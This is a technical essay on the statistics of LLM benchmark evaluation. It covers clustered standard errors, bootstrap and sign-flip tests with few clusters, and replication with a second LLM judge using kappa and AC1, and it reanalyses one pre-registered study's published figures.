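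### What to cluster by

In some cases the cluster is easy to identify. If a benchmark asks five questions about each passage, the passage is the cluster. If researchers sample several answers to each prompt, the prompt is the cluster, and averaging the scores for each prompt before calculating the error has the same effect as clustering. If a judge sees each pair in both orders, the question is the cluster, so 200 questions yield 400 verdicts but at most 200 independent observations. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote six paraphrases of each of 30 questions and resampled whole questions, treating the 180 prompts as 30 units.

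Attack prompts written from the same template are related, just as questions about the same passage are. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example with 25 prompts per template. Even with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts.

Clusters can also belong to larger clusters. GSM-Symbolic has 250 templates, but its designers derived them from only 100 original questions, some of which exist in three levels of difficulty. Qiu at first split the data by template within each difficulty level, and found that 28 to 37 of the original questions ended up on both sides. The safe choice is usually to cluster by the largest unit that the designers drew as new material, which here is the original question.

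The combinations in the test case may not be independent either. Each one joins topics from two of a field's eight subareas, so 10 combinations must use some subareas more than once. Combinations that share a subarea may favour the same selector, but clustering by combination treats them as independent. Chacón Sartori and García don't report how strong this overlap is.

Judge models can form clusters too. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested whether 25 judges from six providers changed their verdicts when the instructions were reworded. Because models from one company share training data and methods, the researchers clustered the judges by company, and two of their four claims no longer held. Models from different companies are also far from independent. The design effect formula implies that judges with an average correlation of ρ, however many there are, can't provide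 more evidence than 1/ρ independent judges. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured average correlations of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, which put the limits at about 2.0 and 1.4 judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the same formula to the errors of nine judges from seven model families and found that they provided about as much evidence as two independent judges.

Topic categories are the difficult case for clustering. Chemistry questions resemble each other more than they resemble law questions, so their results may well be correlated, but that alone doesn't mean researchers should cluster by subject.

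### A sample of categories or the whole list

Economists have argued for years about whether to cluster standard errors, usually by state or region. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that there are two reasons to do so. Either researchers sampled some clusters from a larger population and want to draw conclusions about the rest, or whole clusters received the same treatment, as when every farmer in a village gets the same seed. They reject the common view that correlation within groups is itself a reason to cluster. In a paired benchmark both systems answer every question, so only the sampling of clusters matters.

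They also argue against clustering as a precaution, because it can make standard errors much too large. In US census data on 2.6 million people, they estimated the effect of some college education on earnings. The ordinary standard error was 0.0012, and the one clustered by state was 0.0269. The data covered every state, and a method that took this into account gave 0.0035. The ordinary error was therefore too small by a factor of about three, and the clustered one too large by a factor of nearly eight.

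Whether the clusters are a sample depends on how the benchmark was built and what a researcher wants to conclude from it, so it can't be determined from the results alone. Passages are almost always a sample, because researchers want conclusions that apply beyond the particular passages in a benchmark, such as the 588 in DROP. The answer is less obvious for MGSM. Miller clusters by mathematics problem, which treats the 10 languages as a fixed list. A researcher who wanted to know whether a result would hold in an eleventh language would have to cluster by language instead.

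By this test, Chacón Sartori and García were right to cluster their own questions. Their taxonomy produced 700 candidate combinations per field and they used 10, and a reader wants to know whether GADMEC would also win on the other 690. (They didn't pick the 10 purely at random, so even the clustered error is only a guide.)

They then suggest that the standard should apply well beyond their own study, for example to MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories such as writing and coding, and AlpacaEval has 805 instructions from five source datasets. They did not test the standard on either benchmark, and the case for clustering is weaker there.

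Suppose model A wins nine of the ten questions in each of four MT-Bench categories and four of the ten in each of the other four. Its win rate is 52 out of 80, or 65%, which is 15 points above an even split. If the goal is to measure performance on only these eight categories, a repeat of the study would use new questions from the same eight, so the differences between categories add no uncertainty. The standard error is then about 4.5 points, slightly less than the 5.3 points from ignoring categories, and A's lead is more than three standard errors. Clustering by category raises the standard error to 8.8 points, so the same lead is only 1.7 standard errors.

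Both calculations are correct. The smaller error applies if the claim is only that A is better across these eight kinds of task. Claiming that A would also be better across kinds of task that MT-Bench leaves out requires the larger error, because there are effectively only eight observations for that claim.

Qiu found the same contrast in real data from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Qiu divided the problems into 35 cells by subject and difficulty. When each draw took problems from only 12 of the cells, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time, and treating the cells as clusters raised this to 95%. When every draw kept the same mix of cells, the ordinary intervals contained the true score 99% of the time. Problems within a cell were correlated in both designs, but only the first design needed a correction for it. Qiu therefore recommends fixing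 the mix of subjects and difficulty levels first, then clustering only by sources that still vary.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Error bars are wider for the population, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the population. Clustering by category also treats the benchmark's categories as a sample from a wider population of categories.

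People mostly cite MT-Bench to say that one chatbot is better than another, not to make a claim about its eight categories. For such a broad claim, the wider error from clustering by category is arguably more honest. It gives some idea of how much A's lead depends on the mix of tasks, but it can't show how A would do on a quite different kind of task, because the categories were chosen to cover important uses and not drawn at random from all possible uses.

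AlpacaEval's sources look more like a sample, since instructions could have come from many other datasets. But there are only five sources, averaging 161 instructions each. If ρ were 0.05, the 805 instructions would provide about as much information as 89 independent ones, and adding more from the same five datasets could never raise that number above 100. To make claims about instructions in general, a team would do better to add sources. If it only wants to compare two systems on AlpacaEval's existing mix, it can calculate standard errors without clustering by source, provided it says so and makes this choice before seeing which standard error makes the result significant.

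## Significance tests when there are few clusters

To calculate a clustered standard error, researchers have to estimate how much results vary between clusters. DROP has 588 clusters, which is plenty, but each field in the test case has only 10. An estimate of spread from 10 clusters is typically off by about a quarter. When the estimate is too small, an unremarkable lead looks significant.

Chacón Sartori and García report three tests that handle this problem differently, and the choice of test can matter a lot. Suppose systems A and B answer 100 questions in five clusters of 20, with no ties, and A wins 60%, 55%, 65%, 45% and 70% of the questions in the five clusters, or 59 of the 100 overall. The binomial test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.044, so a researcher who ignored the clusters would call A significantly better.

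The five win rates have a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points, slightly less than the 11 points that independent questions would produce by chance, so there is no sign of correlation within clusters. Where the tests below disagree with the binomial test, they do so because there are few clusters.

### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap simulates repeating the study with different clusters. A program draws five clusters at random from the five in the data, putting each one back before the next draw, so some clusters can appear several times and others not at all. It calculates A's win rate in the new set, then repeats this, usually thousands of times. The one-sided p-value is the share of these sets in which A wins 50% or less. Questions from the same cluster always stay together, so the method allows for correlation between them without a formula for it.

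The bootstrap resamples the five clusters with replacement, which gives only 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely draws, few enough to count. A's win rate is 50% or lower in 51 of them, for a p-value of 0.016. All 51 include the fourth cluster, the only one A lost, at least three times. The p-value looks like stronger evidence than the binomial test's 0.044, even though the bootstrap is supposed to be more cautious.

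The p-value is too small for two reasons. First, the resampled sets scatter around the average of these particular clusters, which multiplies the variance estimate by (*G* − 1)/*G* for *G* clusters and makes it a fifth too small in this case. Second, the method treats the estimated spread as exact. With 10 clusters, the distortion is smaller but still matters. If cluster results are roughly normally distributed, the actual false-positive rate is about 7.6% for a one-sided test at 0.05 and about 3.1% for one at 0.0125.

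Qiu measured a similar effect in model scores. On GSM-Symbolic, 95% intervals from a cluster bootstrap contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On SWE-bench Verified, coverage fell from 91% with eight repositories to zero with one, because resampling a single cluster always returns the same data.

The plain bootstrap is a reasonable choice when there are hundreds of clusters. *MisleadQA* (2026), a study of how models cope with misleading context, resampled 489 source clusters 10,000 times. It reported 97.5% intervals instead of 95% for its two primary comparisons, to apply the Bonferroni correction.

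### The wild-cluster bootstrap

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2008, proposed a method for data with few clusters. They wrote it for regression, but it is simpler for a win rate:

1. Subtract 50% from each cluster's win rate. In the example this leaves +10, +5, +15, −5 and +20 points.
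2. Divide the average, 9 points, by its standard error, which the spread between clusters puts at 4.3 points. The result, 2.09, is the t-statistic.
3. Multiply each cluster's figure by its own random weight. The weights have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so they create artificial data in which neither system is better on average.
4. Calculate the t-statistic of the artificial data, with a new standard error.
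5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The one-sided p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics that are at least 2.09.

The wild bootstrap assumes there is no lead and counts how often one as large as the observed lead appears by chance, whereas the plain bootstrap starts from the observed lead and counts how often it disappears. The wild bootstrap also recalculates the standard error for each bootstrap sample, which lets it account for how unreliable that standard error is.

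Cameron and colleagues recommend weights of +1 or −1 with equal probability. With five clusters, this allows only 2⁵ = 32 different sets of artificial data, so 999 draws repeat the same 32. Webb (2014), in *Reworking Wild Bootstrap Based Inference for Clustered Errors*, proposed six equally likely weights instead: ±√(3/2) (about ±1.22), ±1 and ±√(1/2) (about ±0.71). Five clusters then allow 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) recommends such weights for fewer than about 12 clusters, and Chacón Sartori and García used them with their 10 clusters. In the example, 427 of the 7,776 combinations have a t-statistic of at least 2.09, so the p-value is 0.055.

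Webb simulated data with no real effect and counted how often each method gave a significant result at the 5% level. An ideal method would do so 5% of the time. The table also includes Cameron and colleagues' figure for the cluster bootstrap, which comes from the same design.

| Method | 5 clusters | 10 clusters | 20 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standard error | 47.1% | 48.8% | 49.5% |
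| Clustered standard error | 21.0% | 13.4% | 9.3% |
| Standard error from the cluster bootstrap | 15.2% | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Wild-cluster bootstrap, six-point weights | 7.0% | 5.6% | 5.2% |

These are regressions with a strong correlation within clusters, which is a harder problem than testing a win rate. The methods should rank in the same order on benchmarks, but the exact percentages will differ.

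Chacón Sartori and García worry that 10 clusters may be too few, and cite Cameron and colleagues as recommending at least 20 to 30. But the working paper by Cameron and colleagues reports that, although standard tests produce too many false positives with 5 to 30 clusters, the wild bootstrap did well with as few as six.

The method does assume that the clusters are independent of each other. *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) points out that it also needs either many clusters or clusters that closely resemble each other. In a regression, resemblance means that the explanatory variables vary in the same way within every cluster. A win rate has no explanatory variables, so this condition is much easier to meet, especially when the clusters are equal in size.

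The finer grid of p-values can also give a false sense of precision. Webb analysed the effect of tax credits for graduates in four Canadian provinces. With weights of ±1, the p-value for the share of university graduates could have been anything from 0 to 0.125, and with six weights it was between 0.042 and 0.043. The second result is easier to report, but it still rests on evidence from only four provinces.

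### The sign-flip test

The sign-flip test starts from the same five figures, +10, +5, +15, −5 and +20, which average +9. If A and B are equally good, a cluster that favoured A by 10 points could just as easily have favoured B by 10. The test therefore goes through all 32 ways of assigning a plus or minus to the five figures, using no random numbers, and counts how many average at least +9.

Three of the 32 possible sign combinations give an average of +9 or higher. One is the actual result. Another makes the −5 positive, which raises the average to +11. The third makes the −5 positive and the +5 negative, which leaves the average at +9. The one-sided p-value is therefore 3/32, or 0.094. The two-sided test also includes the three mirror-image combinations, which average −9 or lower, so its p-value is 6/32, or 0.19.

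The same 59 wins therefore have a one-sided p-value of 0.016, 0.044, 0.055 or 0.094, depending on the test. A team that calculated all four and published the lowest would report a strong result, even though the sign-flip test gives a weak one.

The sign-flip test and the wild bootstrap are closely related. For a win rate with clusters of equal size, a wild bootstrap with weights of ±1 that goes through every combination *is* the sign-flip test. Dividing by the standard error makes no difference, because Cai and colleagues prove that it leaves the order of the results unchanged. Chacón Sartori and García take the agreement between their two tests as reassurance that the small number of clusters isn't distorting the result. It is some reassurance about the random weights, but two versions of nearly the same test would probably agree even if an assumption they share were wrong. (They also put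 the agreement at within 0.005 for all four primary comparisons, but for one of them the printed values differ by 0.0071.)

These methods all assume that clusters are independent, which may not be fully true of the test case because some of its combinations share subareas. *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) notes that there must also be no negligibly small clusters.

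The sign-flip test also requires symmetry, meaning that when the systems do not really differ, a cluster is as likely to favour A by a given amount as to favour B by that amount. This holds if the systems are equally good on every topic, but it can fail if they are equal only on average. Suppose A's true win rate is 45% on four-fifths of all possible topics and 70% on the rest, which averages 50%. A benchmark whose clusters are 10 random topics has an 11% chance of containing only topics of the first kind. With enough questions per topic, B would win all 10, and the two-sided p-value would be 0.002.

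The test is exact only under symmetry, and 10 clusters are too few to check symmetry properly. For systems that differ modestly across topics, symmetry is probably a close enough assumption. It is less plausible for a specialised system that does extremely well on a few topics and slightly worse on everything else.

### The smallest possible p-value

The observed result is always one of the 2*ᴳ* sign combinations, so the one-sided p-value can't be lower than 1/2*ᴳ*, however large A's lead is. A two-sided test also counts the combination with every sign reversed, so its minimum p-value is 2/2*ᴳ*.

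| Clusters | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

With five clusters, a two-sided sign-flip test cannot give a p-value of 0.05 or less, even if A wins every question. A 95% confidence interval from the same test would include every possible win rate. Cai and colleagues describe the method as suitable for as few as five clusters when testing at the 10% level, and they put the minimum for the 5% level at six. The test case used a threshold of 0.0125 for its four hypotheses, which requires at least seven clusters for a one-sided test and eight for a two-sided one.

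Chacón Sartori and García want to extend their standard to other benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, but with AlpacaEval's five sources as clusters, no result could pass a two-sided sign-flip test at 0.05. With MT-Bench's eight categories as clusters, a result could pass at 0.0125, but only if one system led in every category. The standard calls for the sign-flip test when there are few enough clusters to check every combination of signs. It should also set a minimum number of clusters, since no result can pass at 0.05 with fewer than six.

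The six-point weights allow p-values below the minimum but don't add evidence. Chacón Sartori and García report a wild-bootstrap p-value of 0.0007 for BM25's win over GADMEC in materials science. With 10 clusters, the sign-flip test can't produce a p-value below 0.00098, so the smaller figure depends on the random weights. The result is strong either way, but differences between p-values that small mean very little with so few clusters.

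### The p-values in the test case

Chacón Sartori and García give all three p-values for each of their four registered comparisons:

| GADMEC against | Field | Win rate | Cluster bootstrap | Wild-cluster bootstrap | Sign-flip test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Computer science | 57.4% | 0.0251 | 0.0515 | 0.0586 |
| Greedy | Materials science | 58.9% | 0.0205 | 0.0394 | 0.0391 |
| MMR | Computer science | 60.1% | 0.0000 | 0.0043 | 0.0078 |
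| MMR | Materials science | 61.7% | 0.0025 | 0.0201 | 0.0234 |

(The 0.0000 means that none of the 10,000 resampled sets had a win rate of 50% or less, so it is best read as "below 0.0001".)

The registered plan specified a one-sided cluster bootstrap with a threshold of 0.0125, and both comparisons with MMR pass that test. The paper instead bases its decisions on the wild bootstrap, and only the computer science comparison with MMR passes. The headline result of "one out of four" therefore comes from a test that the researchers did not register as the deciding one, and the paper's summary of its deviation log doesn't mention the switch.

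The switch made the results look weaker, so it probably wasn't meant to favour the researchers' own method. It also improved the statistics, because the plain bootstrap gives too many false positives with 10 clusters. But the registered analysis gives two significant results, and a paper about pre-registration should have said so plainly.

The rest of this re-examination is arithmetic on the printed figures, without the underlying verdicts. With at most 200 decided comparisons each, the binomial p-values can't be lower than about 0.02, 0.007, 0.003 and 0.0007, in the order of the table, so the first misses 0.0125. The number of significant results under each test is:

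| Test | Pass 0.05 | Pass 0.0125 |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial (estimated) | 4 | 3 at most |
| Cluster bootstrap (registered) | 4 | 2 |
| Wild-cluster bootstrap | 3 | 1 |
| Sign-flip | 3 | 1 |

### Why the p-values rise

Chacón Sartori and García attribute the gap between the first two p-value columns to differences between clusters, and describe it as the effect of accounting for correlation. However, the plain cluster bootstrap also accounts for correlation, because it resamples whole clusters. The wild bootstrap mainly adds a correction for the small number of clusters.

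For the 57.4% result, the spread of about 12 points between clusters implies a standard error of 12/√10, or 3.8 points, compared with 3.5 if the questions were independent. The larger standard error raises the one-sided p-value from about 0.02 to about 0.026, close to the 0.0251 in the table. Using the standard t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty of estimating the spread from 10 clusters, raises it further to about 0.041. The wild bootstrap gives a slightly higher value of 0.0515.

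So most of the increase comes from having only 10 clusters. It's still right to include that increase, because nobody could have known beforehand that the clustering would be mild. But the study mostly shows that 10 clusters are too few to confirm a win rate of 57% or 59%. It is weak evidence that related questions inflate benchmark results.

Cluster-aware tests can also make a result look *more* significant. The hybrid of GADMEC and BM25 beat BM25 in computer science with a win rate of 57.0% and a wild-bootstrap p-value of 0.0007. A binomial test on 200 comparisons would give about 0.03 for that win rate. GADMEC had nearly the same win rate against Greedy, 57.4%, but its wild-bootstrap p-value was 0.0515.

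A 57.0% win rate can have a p-value of 0.0007 only if the standard deviation between clusters was about 5 points, less than half of what chance alone should produce. The clusters probably agreed this closely by luck. A sensible safeguard is to calculate both the ordinary and the clustered standard error and use the larger, unless there is a good reason to expect clusters to be unusually alike.

The same thing happened to a lesser degree in the registered comparisons. GADMEC's lead over MMR was larger in materials science than in computer science, but only the computer science lead passed the strict threshold, because the computer science clusters were more consistent. These estimates of spread are so rough that the difference between passing and failing may not mean much.

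### One-sided or two-sided

The paper's registered hypotheses are one-sided, but it doesn't state whether the wild-bootstrap and sign-flip p-values are one-sided or two-sided. This matters for the comparison of GADMEC with MMR in materials science. If the printed values are two-sided, the one-sided values are half as large, about 0.010 and 0.012. Both would fall below the 0.0125 threshold, and the headline result would be two out of four under every cluster-aware test.

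The four p-values in the table may be two-sided. With 10 clusters, every sign-flip p-value is a multiple of 1/1024, and these four correspond to 60, 40, 8 and 24 sign combinations. All four counts are even, as a two-sided test requires, because reversing every sign in a combination gives an equally extreme result.

But a one-sided count is also even if any cluster splits exactly 10–10, because flipping the sign of that cluster's zero difference doesn't change the total. With 10 clusters of 20 questions and a win rate of 58%, the chance of at least one such split is about three in four. Four even counts are therefore not very surprising in a one-sided test.

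The size of the p-values, however, suggests that the wild bootstrap's are one-sided. Applying the standard correction for 10 clusters to the plain bootstrap's 0.0251 and 0.0205 gives one-sided values of about 0.048 and 0.042, close to the wild bootstrap's 0.0515 and 0.0394. Two-sided values would be around 0.10 and 0.08. The arithmetic is unfortunately least clear for the deciding comparison, MMR in materials science, where the same calculation gives 0.013 one-sided and 0.026 two-sided, and the printed 0.0201 is about halfway between them. Presumably the same code produced all four rows, so the one-sided reading is more likely, which would make "one out of four" correct for the wild bootstrap.

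### What the code and per-cluster data would settle

Chacón Sartori and García say their project repository contains the code, the judge's verdicts and a file of bootstrap p-values. The code would show whether the tests are one-sided. The wins and losses in each of the 10 clusters would be enough to recalculate everything in the table, including the missing binomial p-values, and to calculate the spread for each comparison. The paper's text gives only one figure for the spread, about 12 points.

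The same data would show whether any result depends on a single cluster. *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (MacKinnon, 2026) favours standard errors calculated by leaving out one cluster at a time. Readers should know if GADMEC's lead over MMR in computer science would stop being significant without one combination of subfields.

MacKinnon argues that no method is always reliable, and advises researchers to run several and see whether they agree. This is good advice for judging a result, but it also gives researchers a choice of p-values. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which has 20 clusters, reports a p-value of 0.025 from its standard test of one effect on harmful answers and 0.18 from its cluster bootstrap. The paper treats 0.025 as its main result, arguing that the bootstrap was unstable because a few resampled sets contained almost no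 variation in harmful answers. This explanation is plausible, since the effect kept its direction in 99.5% of the resampled sets. It would be more convincing if the researchers had decided which test to trust before seeing that the two disagreed.

A different design could have given the test case more clusters, which reanalysis can't do. The same 200 questions per field could have covered 40 combinations with five questions each, instead of 10 with 20 each. The taxonomy had more than enough combinations, although the researchers would have had to collect more papers. If correlation within clusters had stayed as low as it appears to be, a 57.4% win rate would have had a one-sided p-value of about 0.02 instead of 0.05.

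## Replication with a second judge

Adding clusters makes a win rate more precise, but every verdict still comes from one judge. If Claude Opus 4.7 favors the kind of answer that GADMEC's evidence leads to, that preference affects every question. The standard therefore requires a second judge to score the same answers with the same prompt.

Changing the judge can reverse the order of two models. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models graded three chatbots' answers to MT-Bench on a scale of 1 to 10. GPT-5.2 gave its own answers an average of 8.67 and those of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, an average of 6.10. Qwen gave its own answers 8.02 and GPT-5.2's 7.91, although the other judges together ranked Qwen last of the three.

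More questions don't help with this. In Zhu and colleagues' model, the variance of a benchmark score includes a term for judge bias,

(σ²/*K*) × (*J* − *K*)/(*J* − 1),

where *J* is the number of judges in the pool, σ² is the variance of their biases and *K* is the number that the researchers use. The number of questions doesn't appear in it. With 80 questions and one judge, this term made up more than 94% of the total variance. That figure probably overstates the problem for pairwise comparisons, because a judge that is harsh on everyone is equally harsh on both systems. Only a preference for one of them affects the win rate.

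### How it differs from other checks

Calling the same judge again measures its noise but doesn't remove its preferences. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took a majority vote over five calls to the small judge Qwen3-1.7B on a deliberately tricky set of answer pairs. Accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the judge mostly repeated its mistakes.

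Repeated calls are still useful for interpreting a second judge's results. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often each judge agreed with itself on an identical prompt before testing reworded prompts, so that they would not attribute ordinary noise to the wording. Chacón Sartori and García compared two judges but called each only once per pair, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement between them is noise.

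A voting panel combines several judges' verdicts into a single measurement. Unless researchers also report each judge's results separately, readers can't see whether the conclusion depends on one judge.

Of these checks, only validation against people, which compares a judge's verdicts with human ones, directly tests whether the judge gives higher scores to what people value. Chacón Sartori and García acknowledge that their second judge doesn't replace human validation.

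### Raw agreement, kappa and AC1

The simplest measure is raw agreement, *p*ₒ, the share of questions on which two judges give the same verdict. Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa subtracts the chance part:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect if each judge kept its overall share of each verdict but assigned the verdicts to questions at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

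In computer science, the test case's published percentages for the hybrid against BM25 correspond to 114 wins in 200 with Opus as the judge and 104 in 200 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two judges agreed on 166 questions, so raw agreement is 0.83. Chance agreement is 0.57 × 0.52 + 0.43 × 0.48 = 0.503, so kappa is (0.83 − 0.503) / (1 − 0.503) = 0.658, which matches the published value.

The same raw agreement can give quite different kappas. Norman and colleagues found that 85% agreement with the reference verdicts on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. In the test case, 85.5% agreement between the two judges gives a kappa of 0.705, because chance agreement there is much lower.

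Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly every item falls into one category. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three reviewers classified 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or communities. Their raw agreement was 84%, but kappa was only 0.04, because almost all the trials randomised individuals, which made chance agreement very high. Zec and colleagues conclude that kappa is misleading here and recommend Gwet's AC1 instead. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the same pattern among LLM judges but concludes that raw agreement is the misleading measure. Both conclusions have some merit, because when nearly every case is the same, the data contain little evidence about whether the judges can recognise the exceptions.

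AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

AC1 = (*p*ₒ − *p*ᵧ) / (1 − *p*ᵧ), where *p*ᵧ = [1/(*K* − 1)] Σ π*ₖ*(1 − π*ₖ*).

*K* is now the number of possible verdicts, and π*ₖ* is the average share of verdict *k* across the judges. In the example, the hybrid's average share is 0.545. With two possible verdicts, *p*ᵧ is 2 × 0.545 × 0.455 = 0.496 and AC1 is 0.663, almost the same as kappa.

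Kappa and AC1 diverge when most verdicts favor the same system, and AC1 can then be high even if the judges agree only by chance. Suppose two judges each pick system A on a random 90% of questions without reading the answers. They agree 82% of the time. Kappa is 0, as it should be, but AC1 is 0.78.

### The six re-judged comparisons

DeepSeek re-judged the four registered comparisons and both comparisons between the hybrid and BM25:

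| Comparison | Field | Opus win rate | DeepSeek win rate | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GADMEC against Greedy | Computer science | 57.4% | 57.4% | 87.0% | 0.745 | 0.826 |
| GADMEC against MMR | Computer science | 60.1% | 62.2% | 85.5% | 0.705 | 0.808 |
| GADMEC against Greedy | Materials science | 58.7% | 61.1% | 84.9% | 0.693 | 0.800 |
| GADMEC against MMR | Materials science | 62.1% | 59.4% | 86.4% | 0.731 | 0.819 |
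| Hybrid against BM25 | Computer science | 57.0% | 52.0% | 83.0% | 0.658 | 0.663 |
| Hybrid against BM25 | Materials science | 43.7% | 41.7% | 77.0% | 0.535 | 0.694 |

(Two of the Opus figures differ slightly from the main results because they cover only the 199 pairs that both judges scored.)

The AC1 column is inconsistent. The last row has lower raw agreement and a lower kappa than the computer science hybrid row above it, but a higher AC1. Solving the AC1 formula for the chance term gives about 0.50 in the computer science hybrid row and about 0.25 in the other five. With verdicts split this evenly, the chance term is about 0.50 for two categories and about 0.25 if "tie" is counted as a third, even if the judges hardly ever call a tie.

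The likely explanation is that the software counted only the categories that appeared in the data. The win rates in the computer science hybrid row are consistent with exactly 200 decided comparisons for both judges, so neither judge seems to have called a tie. The figures in the last row are consistent with as few as one tie per judge, which would be enough to add the third category. This is an inference from rounded numbers, and checking the code would settle it. If it is right, using two categories throughout would lower the AC1 range from 0.66–0.83 to roughly 0.55–0.75, close to the range for kappa.

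Chacón Sartori and García call their AC1 values "substantial-to-almost-perfect", using a scale on which 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect. The scale's creators devised it for kappa and admitted the cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. With two categories, no row would count as almost perfect.

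*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) recommends reporting the judgment scale, the treatment of ties and the full table of verdicts (how often one judge said A while the other said B, and so on) alongside any coefficient. That table would have made the AC1 problem obvious.

### Whether the conclusions replicated

Agreement on which system is better, and by how much, matters more here than agreement on individual questions. In the first row, the judges disagreed on about 26 questions, but the disagreements cancelled out, so the win rates were identical.

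All six comparisons have the same winner under both judges, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. When two judges disagree on 13% of questions, their win rates can differ by at most 13 points and will usually differ by much less. A 7-point lead would reverse only if most of the disagreements went against the leader. The six comparisons also reuse many of the same answers, so they aren't independent.

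The hybrid's win over BM25 in computer science is the weakest case. Its win rate fell from 57% to 52%, but it still counts as replicated because it stayed above 50%. The one-sided binomial p-value for 104 wins in 200 is about 0.31. A cluster-aware test probably wouldn't make the result significant. Even if results varied as little across clusters under DeepSeek as they apparently did under Opus, the 2-point lead over 50% would be only about 1.3 standard errors.

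It would also be wrong to say that DeepSeek contradicted Opus. Since there were no ties, Opus must have preferred GADMEC and DeepSeek BM25 on 22 questions, and the reverse on 12. A split this uneven would occur fairly often by chance (two-sided p-value about 0.12), so the second judge neither confirmed nor refuted GADMEC's win. This matters because the win supports one of the paper's main findings, that adding word matching lets GADMEC overtake BM25 in computer science.

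Chacón Sartori and García don't report p-values for DeepSeek, so readers can't check whether "one out of four" holds for the registered comparisons. If the spread between clusters was about 12 points under DeepSeek too, GADMEC's leads over MMR in computer science and over Greedy in materials science would be roughly 3.2 and 2.9 standard errors. Both would pass the strict threshold, which is about 2.7 standard errors with 10 clusters, and the other two comparisons would not. There may therefore be two significant results under DeepSeek, compared with one under Opus.

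There is no general rule for which judge to trust when two differ. Yang and colleagues compared judges on four datasets with known labels or human preferences, and no judge was best on all of them. GLM-5.1 led on the tricky answer pairs, MiniMax-M2.7 on a broader set of comparisons and mimo-v2-pro on Chatbot Arena votes. Larger or newer judges weren't reliably better. Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, and both were between Qwen3's smallest model and the next size up.

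### Judges that make the same mistakes

Two judges can also agree because they are wrong in the same way. Suppose each pair of answers has a better one, both judges pick the worse one at a rate *e*, and their errors have a correlation of φ. The share of questions on which they disagree is then

2*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − φ).

Opus and DeepSeek disagreed on 13% of questions in the first comparison. If their errors were independent, each judge would be wrong on about 7% of questions, and both would be wrong on 0.5%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, each would be wrong on 18% of questions, and both would be wrong on 11.5%. Both cases produce the same 13% disagreement, so we can't tell them apart from the agreement data.

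A correlation (φ) of 0.56 between judges' errors is realistic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured it among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 answer pairs with known labels. The judges were 91–93% accurate, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the effective-sample-size formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. For two judges the formula reduces to 2/(1 + φ), so at this correlation a second judge adds only about 0.3 of what an independent judge would add.

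*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that LLM judges often make the same errors. Its nine judges classified how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. However, the same nine judges were also worth about two independent ones on a pairwise preference task, and asking them to reason step by step on the sentence task made their errors more alike.

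The standard advice is to choose a second judge from a different company, as Chacón Sartori and García did, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels, the error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. But the three most correlated pairs in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* all came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain and colleagues also found almost no difference between leading judges from the same company and from different ones.

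The measured correlation between the errors of leading judges and those of small open models was very low, 0.07, partly because their error rates differ. If one judge is wrong 8% of the time and the other 34%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.41 even if the weaker judge shares all of the stronger judge's errors. A low correlation is therefore not enough to make a small model a good second judge, and a judge that is wrong on a third of questions is a poor check.

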